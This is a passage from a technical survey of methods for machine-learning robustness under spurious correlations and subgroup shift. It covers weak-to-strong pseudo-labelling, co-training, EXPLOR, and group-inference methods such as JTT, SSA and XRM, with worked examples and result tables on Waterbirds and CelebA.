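Here $\eta_t$ is the minority share in the test data, $M$ measures how far apart the groups are in the teacher's features, and $p_T$, which is at least 2, measures how many group-related dimensions those features have. The student's error falls because it averages out some of the teacher's noise, which reduces $p_T$ to 1, but rises when its unlabelled data differ in composition from the teacher's training data. With $\eta_\ell=0.4$, $\eta_u=0.1$ and a balanced test set, the second term is $0.01M$ for the teacher and $0.09M$ for the student, so the student does worse than its teacher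 whenever $M$ exceeds $12.5(p_T-1)$.

In this model, a teacher with unlimited labelled data would learn the correct function whatever the minority group's share of the data. Its errors come from having too few examples, so the theory does not cover a teacher that relies on the background because doing so is consistent with the labels.

The experiments come closer to that case. Liu and colleagues formed ten teacher-student pairs from five pretrained image networks, kept the networks fixed and trained only a classification layer on top. They used four datasets, shown here with their original minority shares: Waterbirds (5%); BFFHQ (0.5%), where age is the label and gender the spurious feature; ImageNet-9 (zero), where the object is the label and the background the spurious feature; and BG-COCO (5%), where cats are mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors. The gain is the student's accuracy minus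 the teacher's on a balanced test set.

| Dataset | Balanced teacher: pairs whose gain rises with more minority examples | Biased teacher: pairs whose gain falls as unlabelled data become balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| BFFHQ | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| BG-COCO | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| ImageNet-9 | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

These counts are for average accuracy, and those for worst-group accuracy are similar. The result for biased teachers is surprising, but it is less uniform, and the pairs are not independent because they share five networks. The teacher stays the same when its student's data change, so a smaller gain means a less accurate student. This is plausibly because a biased teacher mislabels many minority images, and a balanced unlabelled set contains more minority images.

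This qualifies Chen and colleagues' advice to self-train on large, diverse datasets. In their method, the model relabels the images as it improves, whereas in weak-to-strong training the teacher's labels never change. Diverse unlabelled data help if the first labels are good enough or can improve during training, and may do harm otherwise.

### Retraining on confident examples

Liu and colleagues propose a second round of training to reduce the damage. After the student has trained on all the pseudo-labels, their method, Enhanced-W2S, keeps the fraction of images on which the student's predictions have the lowest entropy. It then retrains the student on the teacher's labels for these images with generalised cross-entropy,

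$$\ell_q=\frac{1-p^{\,q}}{q},$$

where $p$ is the probability that the student gives to the pseudo-label. As $q$ approaches zero, this becomes ordinary cross-entropy, $-\log p$. With $q=0.7$, a pseudo-label to which the student gives a probability of 1% has a loss of 1.37 instead of 4.61. The gradient is $p^q$ times that of cross-entropy, or about 4% of it in this case. A pseudo-label that the student strongly rejects therefore has little influence.

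The table gives the relative improvement over ordinary weak-to-strong training, averaged over pairs. For example, a 32% improvement would raise a worst-group accuracy of 40% to about 53%.

| Dataset | Balanced teacher, biased unlabelled data: average / worst group | Biased teacher, balanced unlabelled data: average / worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 6.3% / 10.1% | 7.7% / 32.2% |
| BFFHQ | 5.5% / 4.1% | 3.1% / 3.6% |
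| BG-COCO | 10.5% / 11.8% | 4.5% / 3.7% |
| ImageNet-9 | 12.2% / – | 11.2% / – |

Average accuracy improved in 67 of 70 combinations of pair, dataset and setting. With a biased teacher, most of the benefit came from selecting images. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 8.6 percentage points lower than with the full method when retraining used all the images, and 2.4 points lower when ordinary cross-entropy replaced the loss. With a balanced teacher, the image selection and the loss mattered about equally.

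The images that a biased teacher's student is confident about belong almost entirely to the majority groups, and nearly all have correct pseudo-labels. The filter thus improves accuracy on minority groups by discarding most of their images. ACE does the opposite and selects the images most likely to be in conflict. Filtering can work here because the pretrained networks already represent the birds well, and the classification layer only has to avoid learning the teacher's mistakes. It would probably help less if the network's features described little except the background.

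The method uses no group labels in training, but the user must choose the fraction of images and the value of $q$. Liu and colleagues searched a grid of up to 14 combinations. They report that when a validation set was required, they took it from the balanced test data. A user without labelled minority examples could not choose settings this way and might see smaller gains.

### When confident predictions are wrong

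Selecting confident predictions works only if most of them are correct. Otherwise the model trains on its own mistakes and becomes more certain of them, which makes them harder to correct. This problem, called confirmation bias, may partly explain why plain pseudo-labelling did worse than ERM on Camelyon17.

Recent evidence comes mainly from test-time adaptation, in which a deployed model updates itself on unlabelled test images without access to the source data. DeYO, a leading method of this kind, adapts only to images that pass a confidence test and a second test based on shuffled image patches. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation*, compared the model's predictions on these images with the true labels and found that only about 60–70% of the predictions were correct. On PACS, DeYO used 28% of the test images, and the model's predictions were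 correct for little more than half of those.

Nguyen and colleagues propose raising the entropy of predictions that are probably wrong and lowering it for those that are probably right. They count a prediction as probably wrong if it changes when they alter the image's style but stays the same when they shuffle its patches, and as probably right in the opposite case. This could catch some predictions based on background texture, which shuffling preserves. But a prediction based on a clear expanse of water might stay the same under both changes, and then the method would neither reinforce nor correct it.

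A good starting model also matters in test-time adaptation. According to *ZeroSiam* (2025), entropy minimisation can lower its loss simply by inflating the model's scores or moving all predictions towards one dominant class, and the risk is greater with weaker starting models.

The final entropy doesn't show which run has gone well either. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran DeYO five times on blurred photographs with different random seeds. The final entropy was between 0.241 and 0.249 in every run, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%, and the run with the lowest entropy reached only 34.6%. Blur is not a subgroup shift, but the result matches the worked example, in which the loss fell whether the model was moving toward the right classifier or the wrong one. Shamsi and colleagues respond by adapting several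 copies of the model, pushing them apart and averaging their predictions, which has the same drawback as averaging DivDis heads.

Language models can fall into the same loop. In test-time reinforcement learning, a model answers a question many times and is rewarded for each answer that matches the most common one. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how, when the most common answer is wrong, this reward makes the model give it more often, which increases its majority in later votes. The most common answer is wrong much more often on difficult questions.

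Under subgroup shift, the wrong pseudo-labels would be concentrated in a few groups. If new images had the same group proportions as the training set, the ordinary ERM network that got 60% of the worst Waterbirds group right would mislabel 40% of that group but less than 3% of all images. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) introduces a test with similarly concentrated errors, in which up to 60% of minority-group labels are wrong and the rest are unchanged. It calls this a previously overlooked challenge, distinct from noise spread evenly over all groups. The test corrupts the labels supplied for training, not a model's own predictions. Pseudo-labels may be harder to handle because a shortcut makes their errors predictable from the image, so a student model can learn them as easily as a correct rule.

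## Pseudo-labels from several different teachers

Liu and colleagues limited the damage from a biased teacher by retraining only on images the student was confident about. Another option is to take labels from several teachers that rely on different features, so that one teacher's correct labels contradict another's mistakes.

Taking a majority vote over the teachers' labels helps when their mistakes fall on different images. Suppose eleven classifiers each label 70% of the images correctly, and their errors are independent. The majority is then right on 92% of the images. If all eleven share the background shortcut and make the same mistakes, the majority is right on only 70%. Voting also doesn't help in a group where most answers are wrong, even if the errors are independent. If each classifier is right on 40% of the waterbirds on land, the majority is right on only 25% of them. Some of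 the teachers must therefore recognise the bird well, and adding more teachers that follow the background is no substitute.

### A shape model and a texture model

In *Combining Diverse Feature Priors*, Jain, Tsipras and Mądry (2021) made teachers differ by restricting the features each could use, a restriction they call a feature prior. Their shape models are ordinary networks trained on outlines, which an edge detector extracts from a greyscale copy of each photograph. The detector is either Canny, which gives plain black-and-white edges, or Sobel, which keeps some texture. Their texture model is a BagNet, which combines evidence from small image patches regardless of their arrangement, so it cannot use an object's overall shape.

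Jain and colleagues measured how much the models' errors overlap by computing the correlation between the sets of test images that two models classify correctly. They used STL-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes, with 100 labelled images per class. Two texture models with different random starting weights had a correlation of 0.49, and two Canny models had a correlation of 0.52. The correlation between a Canny model and a texture model was only 0.21.

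They then used co-training, in which the models label data for each other:

1. Each model trains on the labelled images and then labels all the unlabelled ones.
2. For each class, the two models take turns adding the image they are most confident about to a shared pool, until it holds 5% of the unlabelled images.
3. Both models continue training on the labelled images and the pool.
4. The models label the images again and build a larger pool, which grows by 5% each round and covers the whole unlabelled set after 20 rounds.
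5. An ordinary network trains from scratch on the labelled images and the final pool.

An image can enter the pool twice with different labels if the models disagree about it.

### Tinted photographs and celebrity faces

Jain and colleagues tested co-training on two datasets with a colour-based spurious feature. In tinted STL-10, each class has its own tint in the 1,000 labelled images, and the 3,500 unlabelled images and the test images are untinted. In their version of CelebA, the label is gender and the spurious feature is hair colour. The labelled data contain 500 blond women and 500 men who are not blond, so hair colour and gender are perfectly correlated. The unlabelled data contain 1,000 images from each of the four groups, which gives a mix rate of 0.5.

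The table gives average test accuracy, with Canny as the shape model. The last row is for an ordinary network trained from scratch on the pseudo-labels of either the self-trained shape model or the co-trained pair.

| Model | Tinted STL-10: labels only | Self-training | Co-training | CelebA: labels only | Self-training | Co-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 14.0% | 17.6% | – | 67.1% | 71.6% | – |
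| Texture model | 13.1% | 13.5% | 55.3% | 69.4% | 64.9% | 91.4% |
| Shape model | 56.0% | 57.3% | 57.7% | 80.9% | 85.7% | 89.6% |
| New network trained on the pseudo-labels | – | 57.8% | 57.9% | – | 86.6% | 92.0% |

The texture model did 42 percentage points better with co-training than with self-training on tinted STL-10, and 27 points better on CelebA. On CelebA, self-training alone made it worse, as the theory of Chen and colleagues would suggest for a model that starts out poor.

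These large gains overstate the practical benefit, because a user could have kept the shape model. On tinted STL-10, co-training brought the texture model close to the shape model's level, but the new network was no better than one trained on the shape model's labels alone. On CelebA, the new network gained 5.4 points from co-training. The texture model there had learned something useful besides hair colour, and the shape model improved too.

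It isn't obvious that the correct labels should prevail in a shared pool. If the texture model labelled every blond man a woman, those labels would outnumber the shape model's correct labels for the same men, since the shape model also makes some mistakes. The order in which images enter the pool probably matters. A texture model that combines hair colour with other cues is most confident when the cues agree, so its early labels should go mostly to blond women and non-blond men. The outlines show little hair colour, so roughly half of the shape model's early labels should go to blond men and non-blond women.

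Suppose each model adds 100 labels in the first round. If 50 of the shape model's labels fall on conflicting images and 90% of these are correct, it contributes 45 correct labels and 5 wrong ones. If only 10 of the texture model's labels fall on conflicting images and all are wrong, the pool has 45 correct labels and 15 wrong ones in the groups where hair colour is misleading. The texture model would then rely less on hair colour before it labels the harder images.

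### Combining the models afterwards

Combining the predictions of a shape model and a texture model that were self-trained separately did not have the same effect. Jain and colleagues tried averaging the two models' probabilities, using the more confident model, and using the model that ranked its prediction higher among all its own predictions. On tinted STL-10, the best of these rules had an accuracy of 48.3%, compared with 57.3% for the shape model alone. On CelebA, the best had 84.1%, compared with 85.7%. None of the rules changes what the texture model has learned, so its reliance on colour lowers the combined accuracy.

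Pooling did help on ordinary STL-10, where neither model had a strong shortcut. Two self-trained models with accuracies of 58.4% and 57.8% reached 64.8% together. Co-training and then training a new network reached 67.3%. The advantage of using shape and texture disappeared with more labels. With 4,000 labelled images, co-training with shape and texture reached 77.4%, while co-training with two ordinary networks reached 78.9%.

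### Gains by group

The next table gives the accuracy of the new network in each CelebA group, depending on the source of its pseudo-labels.

| Group | Share of test set | Canny, self-trained | Canny and texture, co-trained | Sobel, self-trained | Sobel and texture, co-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond women | 12.4% | 94.4% | 96.9% | 96.0% | 96.8% |
| Other women | 48.9% | 77.3% | 86.7% | 73.4% | 84.4% |
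| Blond men | 0.9% | 78.3% | 79.4% | 70.6% | 79.4% |
| Other men | 37.8% | 96.2% | 97.5% | 96.6% | 97.9% |

With Canny, most of the average gain came from women who are not blond. Accuracy on blond men rose by 1.1 points, or two of the 180 test images. Worst-group accuracy rose by only about two points with Canny, compared with about nine with Sobel. The 95% confidence intervals for blond men extend five or six points either way, so the size of the worst-group gain is uncertain.

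### Information from the choice of features

Jain and colleagues also tested co-training on CelebA with unlabelled data in which every woman was blond and no man was (a mix rate of zero). Co-training still raised the texture model from 69.4% to 76.5%, because the shape model's mistakes were not tied to hair colour, which weakened its link to the pseudo-labels. But the overall benefit was small. The shape model reached 82.2% with co-training, compared with 80.9% when trained on the labels alone, and the new network reached only 78.5%.

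The choice of edge detection favours gender over hair colour because it removes most of the colour. If the task were to classify hair colour, the same shape model would push the texture model towards the wrong feature. A user must therefore have some idea of what the spurious feature is, or at least what kind of feature defines the label.

The method also needs a prior that hides the spurious feature. Both datasets met this need easily because their spurious feature was a colour. A forest background in Waterbirds, by contrast, has a recognisable texture and leaves edges in an outline drawing, so both models might learn it and then reinforce each other's mistakes.

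### EXPLOR: many teachers and no target data

*Reliable OOD Virtual Screening with Extrapolatory Pseudo-Label Matching* (Qu, Vaduri and colleagues, 2024) presents EXPLOR, which uses random subsets instead of chosen priors to make its teachers differ. It requires one labelled dataset and no unlabelled target data. Its main application is virtual screening, in which a model ranks a large library of molecules so that chemists can test the most promising ones. The molecules worth finding often differ from those in the training data.

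Training begins with $K$ teachers, each of which fits a random subset of the training examples using a random subset of their features. In the main version, the teachers are 1,024 XGBoost classifiers, each combining many small decision trees. Another version uses 64 D-BAT networks.

EXPLOR then creates new inputs by moving the training points outward. A function $\varphi$ converts an input $x$ to a shorter list of numbers $z=\varphi(x)$, its position in a latent space centred on zero. The expansion is

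$$z'=(1+|\epsilon|)\,z,\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2),$$

with a new random $\epsilon$ for each point. If $\epsilon$ is 0.5 or −0.5, the point $(2,-1)$ moves to $(3,-1.5)$. A decoder can turn $z'$ back into an ordinary input. In their experiments, Qu and colleagues used the 128 leading principal components of the data as the latent space and trained on these coordinates directly, so they needed no decoder.

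Nobody knows the true labels of the expanded points, so each teacher labels them. The student is a network with shared layers and one head per teacher. Let $g_j(x)$ be the label from teacher $j$ and $h_j(x)$ the probability that head $j$ gives to the positive label. For a set of points $S$, the matching loss compares each head with its own teacher,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{match}}(S)=\frac{1}{|S|K}\sum_{x\in S}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\ell\big(h_j(x),g_j(x)\big),$$

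where $\ell$ is the cross-entropy. The mean loss compares the average of the heads with the average of the teachers,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{mean}}(S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}\left|\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}h_j(x)-\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}g_j(x)\right|.$$

The full objective has three terms,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{mean}}(D)+\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{match}}(D)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{match}}(\mathrm{Ex}(D)),$$

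where $D$ is the original training data, $\mathrm{Ex}(D)$ is the expanded data, and $\lambda$ is 0.5 in the experiments. The true labels do not appear in this objective. They affect the student only through the teachers.

Suppose three teachers label a molecule 1, 1 and 0, and their heads give probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8. The labels and the probabilities both average two thirds, so the mean loss is zero, but the third head gives 0.8 when its teacher's label is 0, and the matching loss is 0.88. The matching loss preserves the differences between teachers, and the shared layers have to represent features from which simple heads can recover all the teachers' rules. The final prediction averages all the teachers and all the heads, so half of it is the ordinary ensemble of teachers.

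### Limits on the variety of the teachers

Random feature subsets can keep some teachers from using a shortcut, but only if few features carry it. Suppose each teacher uses a random half of the features. If a single feature carries the shortcut, half of the teachers lack it. If any one of ten features is enough to use the shortcut, only about one teacher in 1,024 lacks all ten. An image background affects thousands of pixels, so random subsets of pixels would rarely exclude it.

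The expansion does not create the missing groups either. If the first coordinate represents the bird and the second the background, with waterbirds on water at $(1,1)$ and landbirds on land at $(-1,-1)$, then a waterbird on land would be at $(1,-1)$. Moving the training points outward only gives points such as $(1.5,1.5)$. Multiplying $z$ by a positive number also never changes the sign of a linear score $w\cdot z$, so two such linear rules that agree on a training point agree on every point expanded from it. Decision trees can disagree on the expanded points because their thresholds need not pass through the centre, but these disagreements may be unrelated to the core feature.

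### Stability and the choice of teacher

To test stability, Qu and colleagues trained each method 30 times on random subsets of the training data and measured the variance of the predicted probabilities for the same test molecules. The three tasks were to predict whether a molecule blocks hERG, a potassium channel in the heart; whether it is toxic to A549 human cells; and whether it is active on the liver enzyme CYP2D6.

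| Method | hERG | A549 | CYP2D6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained by ERM | 0.117 | 0.119 | 0.156 |
| EXPLOR network without the teachers | 0.023 | 0.028 | 0.025 |
| Full EXPLOR | 0.015 | 0.019 | 0.016 |

The highest possible variance is 0.25, when half of the models give a probability of zero and the other half give one. EXPLOR is much more stable than a network trained by ERM, but the table doesn't include the average of the teachers on their own. This average should also be stable, because averaging many classifiers removes much of the variation between them. Full EXPLOR averages the teachers' average with the network's prediction. If the two are not negatively correlated, the hERG figures imply a variance of between 0.009 and 0.037 for the teachers' average. The teachers alone could therefore be more or less stable than full EXPLOR, so the test does not show how much stability the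 student adds.

A separate experiment compares full EXPLOR with its teachers for four teacher types. The score is low-recall AUPRC (average precision up to a recall of 0.2), expressed in per cent and averaged over the same three tasks.

| Teachers | Teachers alone | Full EXPLOR | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 95.87 | 96.64 | 0.77 |
| Random forest | 95.72 | 96.15 | 0.43 |
| Single decision tree | 92.18 | 94.15 | 1.97 |
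| D-BAT | 91.62 | 93.81 | 2.19 |

The student improved on every type of teacher, and by more when the teachers were weaker. The choice of teacher mattered more than the student, since XGBoost teachers alone beat full EXPLOR with D-BAT teachers by two points. On hERG, XGBoost teachers alone scored 94.4 and full EXPLOR 94.7, a difference no larger than the standard error. Outside chemistry, on medical data, the student scored higher than its XGBoost teachers for hospital readmission (67.6 against 58.3) but lower for sepsis (77.0 against 78.6).

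Qu and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to the shared layers. When they reduced both hidden layers from 512 units to 32, the EXPLOR network's score fell by 0.8 points, compared with 4.4 for a network trained by ERM. Merging all the heads into one output after training lowered the larger network's score by only 0.2 points, so the separate heads seem to matter mainly during training.

They also found that heads and teachers are strongly correlated on molecules that the teachers classify correctly and more weakly correlated on the others. They conclude that the student follows its teachers only when they are reliable. But these correlations don't show that the student can detect its teachers' mistakes, because teachers probably err most often on borderline molecules, where even a student that tries only to copy them would match them less closely.

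### Whether lower variance means lower error

Qu and colleagues support the method with a decomposition of the expected loss on new data,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{CE}(y,f)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{CE}(y,\bar f)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\bar f,f)\big].$$

Here CE is the cross-entropy, $f$ is the prediction of a model trained on one random training set, and $\bar f$ is the average prediction over all such sets. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $f$ is from $\bar f$. The last term is the variance, and the other term on the right is the bias. They then replace $\bar f$ in the variance term with the average of the teachers and use the expanded points in place of the target data. This makes the variance term resemble the matching loss on expanded points, so training should reduce the variance. They describe this approximation as heuristic.

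The decomposition does not hold as written, with $\bar f$ as an ordinary average. If two training sets lead to models that give the correct label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the average loss is 0.40, but the terms on the right add up to 0.47. The equation holds if $\bar f$ is a geometric mean, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one, so the mistake is easy to correct and does not affect the general idea.

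The substitutions are a bigger problem. The teachers are trained on subsets of one training set, so their average keeps whatever is peculiar to that set. The expanded points may also look nothing like the target data, as the missing waterbirds on land show.

Even if both substitutions were accurate, a lower variance would leave the bias unchanged. Under a complete spurious correlation, every training set from the source distribution links the label to the background in the same way. If all the resulting models predict from the background with the same confidence, their variance is zero, but they misclassify every waterbird on land. The argument therefore supports using EXPLOR against errors that vary between training sets, but not against a shortcut present in all of them.

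### New molecules instead of minority groups

The experiments are consistent with this narrower reading. In four of the chemical datasets, Qu and colleagues split the molecules by scaffold, the core ring structure that remains after removing the side groups, so that no test molecule shared a scaffold with the training data. In three others, they trained on small molecules and tested on larger ones. They also used four datasets from TableShift, a benchmark of real distribution shifts in tabular data. These four cover lead exposure in children, home-equity credit, hospital readmission and sepsis.

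In a further test, an algorithm divided each of the four scaffold datasets into five clusters, and models were trained on four clusters and tested on the fifth. EXPLOR had the best or joint-best average score on each dataset, but the average weights the five clusters by size, so a poor result on a small cluster could have little effect on it.

None of these tests includes annotations for a spurious feature or reports accuracy for groups in which such a feature conflicts with the label. They show that EXPLOR can rank unfamiliar molecules well, but they don't show that it restores accuracy in minority groups.

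## Guessing which examples belong to the minority group

EXPLOR's teachers supply class labels for examples that have none. Source examples already have class labels but usually lack group labels. In ordinary Waterbirds, 240 of the 4,795 training images show a bird on the wrong background, and anyone who knew which ones could give them more weight in training. Several methods therefore pseudo-label the group instead of the class.

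### Training with true group labels

Group DRO, which earlier comparisons used as a baseline, minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

$$\min_f\;\max_g\;\bar L_g(f).$$

Here $\bar L_g(f)$ is the average loss of the classifier $f$ on the training examples in group $g$, so the 56 waterbirds on land count as much as the 3,498 landbirds on land. The algorithm keeps one weight per group. At each step it multiplies each group's weight by the exponential of a small constant times that group's loss, rescales the weights to sum to one, and trains on the weighted loss.

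Group DRO needs a group label for every training example. It can also overfit small groups and needs strong regularisation, as Nguyen (2022) points out in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*. A network that fits every training image almost perfectly has a loss near zero in all four groups, so Group DRO has little to correct.

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) refits only the last layer of an ERM network on a group-balanced set. It needs far fewer group labels because this set is small and usually comes from the validation data. In Waterbirds, DFR works if the network's features still describe the bird, even though the old last layer relied on the background. The smallest validation group has 133 images in Waterbirds and 182 in CelebA, so the balanced sets, with four equal groups each, have 532 and 728 images.

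With sets this small, the result depends on which majority images the sampling keeps. DFR normally repeats the sampling and penalises large weights, and its published worst-group accuracy on CelebA is 88.3%. Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, sampled only once, did not penalise large weights, and got 62.8%.

### Just Train Twice: errors as group labels

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use no group labels in training. JTT trains an ERM network for a limited number of epochs and collects the training examples it misclassifies, the error set $E$. It then trains a new network to minimise the weighted loss

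$$\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i,$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$, and the weight $w_i$ is $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ for an example in $E$ and 1 for any other. If the early network follows the background, its errors should be mostly birds on the wrong background.

On Waterbirds, the error set contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but these birds made up only 19.1% of the set. The approximate counts below follow from these and the other published rates. The last column assumes, for illustration, that every error counts 50 times.

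| Group | Training images | In the error set | Share of training weight before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 49 | 1% | 14% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 69 | 4% | 20% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 136 | 22% | 44% |
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 4 | 73% | 21% |

More than half of the "minority" examples in the error set are waterbirds on water, where bird and background match. Liu and colleagues suspect that the network misclassifies them because waterbirds are rare as a class. Even so, removing them from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Judging by the table, this may be because landbirds would outweigh waterbirds by more than three to one on water backgrounds without the extra weight on these examples, and water would become a sign of a landbird.

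Replacing every example in JTT's error set with a random one from the same group lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points, so JTT seems to work by changing the group proportions. These proportions need not be equal for accuracy to be high. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated the accuracy of an idealised linear classifier for many mixtures of four groups. Equal proportions gave an average accuracy of 92.1% on balanced test data, and a tenth of the mixtures gave at least 91.8%.

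The length of the initial training matters more. On Waterbirds, JTT did well when the first network trained for 40 to 60 epochs and worse outside that range. A network that trains too long fits the minority images, so its errors no longer identify them. Finding the right length requires group labels on validation data, and JTT did much worse without them.

Updating the error set during the final training doesn't solve this. Recomputing it every 50 epochs gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.6%, but doing so every 10 epochs gave 77.1%. As the final network learns to recognise birds, its errors presumably depend less on the background.

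### Spread Spurious Attribute: predicting the missing half of the label

*Spread Spurious Attribute* (SSA; Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2022) trains a network to predict the spurious feature from a small set of examples labeled with that feature. It also trains the network on its own confident predictions for the remaining images. SSA then uses the network's predictions to complete the group labels for the whole training set, and runs Group DRO with those labels.

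Self-training of this kind tends to under-represent the minority group. In one CelebA experiment, the predictor started with only four images labelled as blond men. When SSA used the same confidence threshold for every group, blond men made up 0.68% of the pseudo-labelled images used to train the predictor, less than their true share of 0.83%. SSA therefore fixes the threshold for the smallest group only, then sets the others so that every group contributes about the same number of images. This raised the share of blond men to 29.5%.

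The predictor then identified the gender of 75.7% of blond men correctly, up from 67.8%, but its accuracy on blond women fell from 98.4% to 92.7%. If these rates hold for all 22,880 blond women and 1,387 blond men in the training data, the pseudo-group "blond men" contains about 1,050 men and 1,670 women. Most of the group is therefore mislabeled, but men make up about 39% of it, compared with 6% of all blond people in the training data.

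Even so, the final classifier reached 86.7% accuracy on the worst CelebA group with 5% of the validation set's group labels, and 89.8% with all of them. On Waterbirds, it reached 87.1% with 5% of the labels, which is only about 60 images, and 89.0% with all of them. In the same experiments, group DRO with true group labels for the whole training set reached 88.5% on CelebA and 89.2% on Waterbirds. The method therefore needs few group labels, but someone must already know which feature is spurious.

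### XRM: two networks that copy each other's mistakes

Cross-Risk Minimization (XRM), introduced in *Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023), also removes that requirement. It trains two networks, each on a random half of the labelled data. Neither network can memorise the half it wasn't trained on, so its mistakes there show what it has learned to generalise.

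An ordinary network gets many minority examples right even on new data, which would spoil the signal. XRM therefore pushes both networks towards the shortcut. If the network that has not trained on an example predicts a class with probability $p$, XRM replaces the example's label with that class with probability

$$\frac{n}{n-1}\left(p-\frac1n\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of classes. The other network then trains on the new label. With two classes, the chance of replacement is zero at $p=0.5$ and 90% at $p=0.95$. Confident mistakes thus pass from one network to the other, and both come to rely more on the background.

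At the end, XRM marks every example for which at least one network's prediction differs from the original label. Each combination of class and mark is a group for Group DRO. XRM marks validation examples the same way, so tuning needs no human group labels either. For the two networks, Pezeshki and colleagues choose the settings that lead to the most replaced labels.

Group DRO with these groups reached 88.1% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group, compared with 86.5% with human group labels, and 89.1% on the worst CelebA group, compared with 88.3%. Across seven datasets, XRM's average was eight points higher than human labels', but this gap comes from one dataset, a version of coloured MNIST whose human-defined groups were unhelpful. Without it, the averages are 79.5% for XRM, 80.1% for human labels and 70.3% for class labels alone.

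According to the paper's text, XRM averages 80.4% on the four most common datasets, while the next-best method without group labels averages 58.9%. But the paper's table lists a method called BAM at 79.8%, so XRM's lead over earlier work is much smaller than the text suggests.

### When an error marks a wrong label

For example, a photograph of a duck in a forest is correctly labelled "waterbird". The network that was not trained on it relies on the trees and predicts "landbird" with a probability of 0.95. XRM will probably replace the label during training, and it marks the image as an error at the end. Group DRO then gives more weight to waterbirds like this one, as intended.

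An annotator might also mislabel a sparrow in the same forest as a "waterbird". The prediction, the probability and the mark would all be the same. Replacing the label happens to correct it while the two networks train, but Group DRO then uses the original labels and puts extra weight on classifying the sparrow as a waterbird. JTT would also train on the wrong label, counting the example $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ times.

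A few wrong labels can make up a large share of a small group. If 1% of the 3,498 landbirds on land were labelled "waterbird", 35 of them would join the 56 real waterbirds on land and make up 38% of the marked group. A classifier that recognised birds could separate the two, since it would agree with the labels of the real waterbirds but not with those of the mislabelled landbirds. But JTT and XRM use errors because no such classifier is available yet. Pezeshki and colleagues note that a related method, CrossSplit, instead treats confident mistakes on unseen examples as evidence of wrong labels.

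Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) report in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* that three landbird species in the Waterbirds dataset are mislabeled as waterbirds. Correcting these labels raised the worst-group accuracy of Group DRO from 90.6% to 94.1%.

### When the easy feature is the right one

JTT and XRM both assume that the feature a network learns most easily is the spurious one. Pezeshki and colleagues tested this assumption on pairs of coloured-digit datasets, with shape as the core feature in one version and colour in the other. The pooled training data were statistically the same for both versions.

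| Training data | Core feature | ERM | XRM with Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour predicts the label better | Shape | 37% | 71% |
| Colour predicts the label better | Colour | 85% | 57% |
| Shape predicts the label better | Shape | 67% | 82% |
| Shape predicts the label better | Colour | 75% | 40% |

XRM wins whenever shape, the harder feature, is the right one, and loses by 28 to 35 points when it isn't. A user can't tell from the training data which row applies. XRM thus replaces group labels with an assumption about the task, much as co-training did by using edge drawings.

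### Diverse Prototypical Ensembles

To, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift*, don't assign examples to groups at all. They freeze an ERM network and replace its last layer with 15 small classifiers, trained on validation data. Each has one prototype per class, a point in feature space, and gives class $y$ the probability

$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{-D(f(x),\,p^{(y)})}}{\sum_k e^{-D(f(x),\,p^{(k)})}},$$

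where $f(x)$ is the feature vector, $p^{(y)}$ the prototype, and $D$ a scaled distance between their directions. The classifiers train one after another, each on a different random subset with equal numbers from every class. A penalty on the inner products between prototypes of the same class pushes them apart, so that different prototypes might cover different subgroups. The final prediction averages all 15.

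The method reached 94.1% accuracy in the worst Waterbirds group whether or not it used group labels to balance the subsets. Bird type and background are already independent in the Waterbirds validation data, so balancing the classes also balances the groups. In the CelebA validation data, only 6% of blond people are men, and using group labels raised accuracy from 84.6% to 90.3%. The main description of the tuning also involves worst-group accuracy on validation data, so the runs without group labels may still have depended on them to some extent.

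Most of the improvement probably doesn't come from the diversity of the prototypes. Going from one prototype per class to 15 improved worst-group accuracy by a relative 3.7%, averaged over four datasets. The whole method raised it from 77.9% to 94.1% on Waterbirds. When To and colleagues had ChatGPT describe the images closest to each prototype, it found shared habitats and poses. They present this as suggestive, and they have no theory of why spreading the prototypes helps.

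### Current results on Waterbirds and CelebA

The table gives worst-group accuracies from comparisons in 2025 and 2026. Three of the methods have not been described yet. MaskTune hides the image regions that a trained model relies on most and continues training. PDE starts with a small group-balanced subset and gradually adds the rest of the data. SAGE, by Luo and colleagues, clusters the training images, generates new ones for rare clusters, and refits the last layer on a generated, balanced set.

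| Method | Group labels in training data | Group labels in validation data | Waterbirds | CelebA | Listed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | None | 73.2% | 44.6% | Luo and colleagues |
| MaskTune | None | None | 86.4% | 78.0% | Luo and colleagues |
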